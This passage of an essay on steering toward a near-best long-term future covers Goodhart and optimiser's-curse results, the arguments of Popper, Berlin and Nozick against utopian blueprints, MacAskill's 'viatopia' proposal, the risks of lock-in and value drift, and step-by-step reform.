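| 3 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

An option estimated at 4 has a lower expected value than one estimated at 2, because the higher estimate makes it likely that the trial was noisy. Expected value eventually rises again here only because no trial can have a noise level above 3. When Neyman lets the size of the errors follow a lognormal distribution, expected value peaks at 0.57, for an estimate of about 2.8, and is lower for every higher estimate.

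*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) contains a general theorem about this. Let V be the true value and X an independent error, and suppose people accept only options whose estimate V + X is at least t. The theorem requires that X be subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it. It also requires that the tail of V be thinner than that of X by a sufficient margin. Then, as t grows,

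E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

Extremely demanding selection yields an option that is, on average, no better than one picked at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online post on the same model, describes how a little selection improves the expected true value, but beyond some point further selection mostly finds larger errors, and the earlier gains disappear.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar result. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then higher scores go with lower true values among the highest-scoring options. The paper gives a rough guide to how selective people can safely be when errors are of this kind. If estimates and true values have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting from the top 1% requires a correlation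 of 0.99995. By the same rule, choosing a future at the 99.99th percentile, where Moorhouse and MacAskill place a best feasible future, would require a correlation of about 0.999999995.

This reverses if the true values have fatter tails than the errors. A future that looks enormously better than the rest then probably is better, because errors are rarely that large. People who think the best use of a star is thousands of times better than most others can reasonably make this argument. But their errors may be just as extreme, for example if hedonium turned out to feel nothing. Suppose an estimate is the true value multiplied by an error factor, and the logarithms of both follow bell curves with equal variance. The halving then applies to the logarithm, so a design that seems 1,000 times as good as the typical one has an even chance of being less than about 32 times as good, which is far less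 than it seemed but still a large advantage.

The assumption that values and errors are independent is probably the weakest. If it holds, even reckless selection does no worse on average than a random choice. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if it fails, the expected value of the selected options can fall without limit, even when the errors average zero at every level of true value. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example of errors that depend on the option. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world with far more lifeless replicas of people than real ones. Someone who searched all possible futures for the most smiles would find that world. Similarly, an ideal that works as a guide among familiar societies may fail in the futures that score highest on it.

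### Popper, Berlin and Nozick on utopia

Philosophers distrusted blueprints for society long before anyone worked out these results. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper contrasted utopian engineering, in which people rebuild a whole society to match an ideal, with piecemeal engineering, in which they find the most urgent evils and fight them one at a time. His main argument for the piecemeal method is that it lets people learn. If a government changes its health insurance and things get worse, people can find the cause and undo it, but if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage. Rebuilding a whole society also requires a powerful central authority, which will tend to silence complaints, including those that would reveal the plan's mistakes. It also takes so long that the next rulers may have a different ideal.

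Someone who thinks most value lies in a narrow target can accept nearly all of this. Her best reply is that learning from mistakes requires being able to undo them. If the first groups to settle distant galaxies can defend them forever, nobody gets a second attempt. A long series of repairs also has no particular tendency to end near a narrow target. People might abolish war, poverty and disease, arrive at common-sense utopia and stop, having achieved almost none of the possible value on a linear view. This is a good reason to think about direction as well as urgent evils, and Popper allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal in mind, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular blueprint.

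In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Isaiah Berlin argued that a world containing all the great goods in full is impossible even in principle, because some of them exclude one another. For example, complete liberty for the strong destroys equality, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He also thought belief in a perfect world was dangerous, because people who expect a permanent solution to every human problem will think almost any sacrifice is worth making for it.

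One can reply to Berlin that the best feasible future need not be perfect. If liberty and equality conflict, one balance between them may still be better than all others. If that balance is hard to find, the conflict makes the target narrower. A large civilisation could also realise goods in separate places when they can't coexist in one society. But Berlin believed that great goods often have no common measure. If he was right, there may be many excellent futures, none better than another, and the completeness condition behind the scale from 0 to 1 fails. We could still say that most futures fall far short of all the excellent ones, but we couldn't justify choosing one of those for everybody on the grounds that it was the best.

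In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single community to be the best one for everybody. He proposed a framework in which many communities pursue their own ideals, people are free to leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on anyone else. To find good communities, people can try to design the best one from scratch, or they can try out many and let the bad ones lose their members. Nozick compared these two methods. The optimiser's curse supports the second, because living in a society for a generation gives people a much better estimate of its value than reading about it does.

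A critic who believes in a narrow target can object that departures are a poor measure of value, because they reflect only the interests of those who exist and are able to leave. A community of minds designed never to want to leave would keep all its members, however little its way of life was worth. Nozick's framework may also waste most of its resources if only a few communities find the best use of a star and the others neither copy them nor trade with them. The framework is therefore more convincing as a way of searching for good societies than as a final arrangement. MacAskill once hoped for something similar in what he called a morally exploratory world, where the best societies would win out over time through individual free choice.

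### Viatopia

More recently, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposed aiming for a good intermediate position. A viatopia is a state of society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for one to a teenager getting a useful education before she knows what she wants to do with her life, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where they are. The proposal concerns the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, because he expects people to face many momentous decisions at once then.

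MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia should contain includes some things that are useful for almost any goal. He borrows this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might be material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. Other features on the list help a society choose well. People should be willing and able to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and decision procedures should help people get as much as possible of what they value. A wide range of futures should stay possible, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

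A final plan specifies how people will live and use their resources, and it succeeds to the extent that they carry it out. A viatopia instead specifies how people will make those decisions, so it can succeed even if its inhabitants abandon every belief its founders held about the good life. It also lets people with rival ideals cooperate before they agree on a final goal, whereas a settlement that divides the galaxies between them is meant to fix the outcome.

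A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, another edition of the essay, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This is a demanding standard. MacAskill estimates that the expected value of a future in which humanity survives is 5–10% of the best feasible future's, so expected value would have to rise at least fivefold before society counted as a viatopia.

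The definition also admits some societies that few people would call well placed. It includes a society with an even chance of a best feasible future and of extinction, and one that is certain to achieve exactly half the possible value with no way to do better. The result also depends on how bad the worst futures are. If the worst one is worth −10,000, a society with more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending there doesn't qualify, even if every other outcome is ideal. For people who reject numerical values, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version seems closer to the ordinary idea of being well placed, and it would exclude the society with an even chance of extinction.

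A reader of the essay objects to its use of "we". The reader suggests that if humanity could agree on where it wants to go, it would have done so already, and that expecting it to agree on a viatopia is utopian too. MacAskill can reply that people who disagree about ends often agree about health, wealth and peace. Agreement on the steering institutions is harder to reach, because a group that is confident of its ideal and expects to win has no obvious reason to protect open debate.

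### Lock-in, drift and endless delay

Suppose people must choose between two ideals, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and have a 60% chance of picking the right one today. If a period of reflection would raise that chance to 90%, the reflection is worthwhile as long as society has at least a two-thirds chance of getting through it with the choice still open. The case for a viatopia therefore depends on both how much people would learn and how long they can keep the choice open.

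#### Committing too early

Someone may settle the matter before the reflection is over. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists developments that could make early choices extremely persistent, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, widespread space settlement, the first immortal beings, and the power to design new kinds of beings or permanently modify oneself. A ruler who sincerely believed in a mistaken ideal might be the worst person to hold such powers, because he would see every later doubt as a threat. He might, for example, design his successors so that they couldn't question the ideal.

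In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. About two thirds would remain, so on his estimate later generations would still have much to decide.

Preventing lock-in may require measures that closely resemble it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises MacAskill for wanting a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could easily decide to keep its position. Hanson also doubts that lock-in would last forever, since even a power that dominated our civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would do little to help anyone living under a mistaken ideal in the meantime. His worry about central power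 is more serious, because MacAskill wants both stability and openness, and one can defeat the other. Giving each restriction an expiry date and dividing the power to renew it among groups with different aims could limit the danger.

#### Changing without deciding

Without a strong central power, values may drift. MacAskill worries that under competition, dominant cultures tend to entrench themselves, so the world comes to consist of cultures that are good at persisting. Even a small difference in growth rates can have this effect if it lasts. Suppose one group grows by 2% a century because it spends everything on expansion, and another grows by 1% because it spends some of its wealth on reflection. The first group's size relative to the second increases by a factor of only 2.7 in 10,000 years, but by about 19,000 in 100,000 years. The reflective group's values could then become irrelevant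 without anyone rejecting them.

#### Never committing at all

Reflection could also go on indefinitely, since every generation can say that its descendants will know more. If each further century carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe or a seizure of power that ends reflection, the chance that it lasts 100 centuries is about 37%. Another century is worthwhile only if it raises the expected value of the eventual choice by more than about 1%, and the gains will presumably shrink as people work through the best arguments. MacAskill thinks the intermediate state might be short in calendar time, because superintelligent systems could do a lot of thinking quickly.

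Another reader of the essay asks whether society should remain a viatopia forever and treat every answer as provisional. This would avoid a final mistake, but how much value it would lose depends on how people can use resources in the meantime. Permanent openness may lose little if they can enjoy very good lives while they deliberate, but it could lose nearly everything if the best use of the stars requires an irreversible commitment. People could also commit only some star systems to well-tested ways of life and leave the others free, which would add variety as a hedge.

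### Improving society one step at a time

If the best future is so hard to find, it may seem better to improve things from where we are than to aim for it. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls this outlook "protopianism". A reader who accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target suggested it to Moorhouse in an online discussion of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays. The essays compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve it so that it reliably moves towards better ones. This crew would probably never reach the island, but on the essays' own account, a crew that aimed for it would probably miss it too, and might neglect the ship on the way.

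Moorhouse agreed with much of this. He accepted that the image of the island leaves out how well things go on board, and that the value of a voyage may depend on its route. He thought the plan most likely to produce a great future could be bad overall if, for instance, it meant concentrating power and hoping the ruler chose well. He recommended asking whether an action makes great futures more likely, but only as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value. He also allowed that taking a desperate gamble may be wrong even when it has the highest expected value.

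Step-by-step improvement has the same problem as a hill-climbing algorithm, which accepts any small change that helps and stops when none does, so it finds only the top of the hill it started on. If the nearest hill has a height of 10, the mountain beyond it has a height of 100, and the valley between them has a height of 1, a society that accepts only improvements will stay at 10. If a society that sets out for the mountain either reaches it or remains in the valley, the journey is worth making when the chance of success is above about 9%.

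But the 100 is only an estimate. If the expected height is half that, the required chance doubles to about 18%, and if errors have fatter tails than heights, a mountain that looks especially high may be no higher than an ordinary one. So the optimiser's curse gives people a reason to stay on a good hill longer than the raw estimates suggest, and to find out how high the mountain is before they set off, which is roughly what a viatopia is for. A viatopia could have local peaks of its own. For example, a society might become excellent at reasoned debate between humans and reject every change that would give a voice to other kinds of minds, because debates would get worse at first.

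Moorhouse hopes that mostly the same actions will make great futures more likely and improve ordinary ones, since concentrated power, for example, looks bad for both. Preventing war and catastrophe plausibly serves both aims too. The two approaches differ more over agreements that solve a problem now by removing options later. Suppose two rival powers could end a dangerous arms race by permanently dividing the reachable galaxies between them. A reformer who takes the most urgent problem first would sign. Someone who wanted a viatopia would prefer a treaty that ended the arms race and postponed the division. But she might have to accept the permanent division, because rivals may be most willing to share while neither knows who would win.

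It is also uncertain how much anyone can do to bring about a viatopia. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is doubt about whether people can improve the long-run future in this way. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he writes that the case for it depends on the concrete actions available, and that nobody has examined the ones he lists in depth. Step-by-step reformers have an advantage here because they can usually see within a few years whether a reform has worked.
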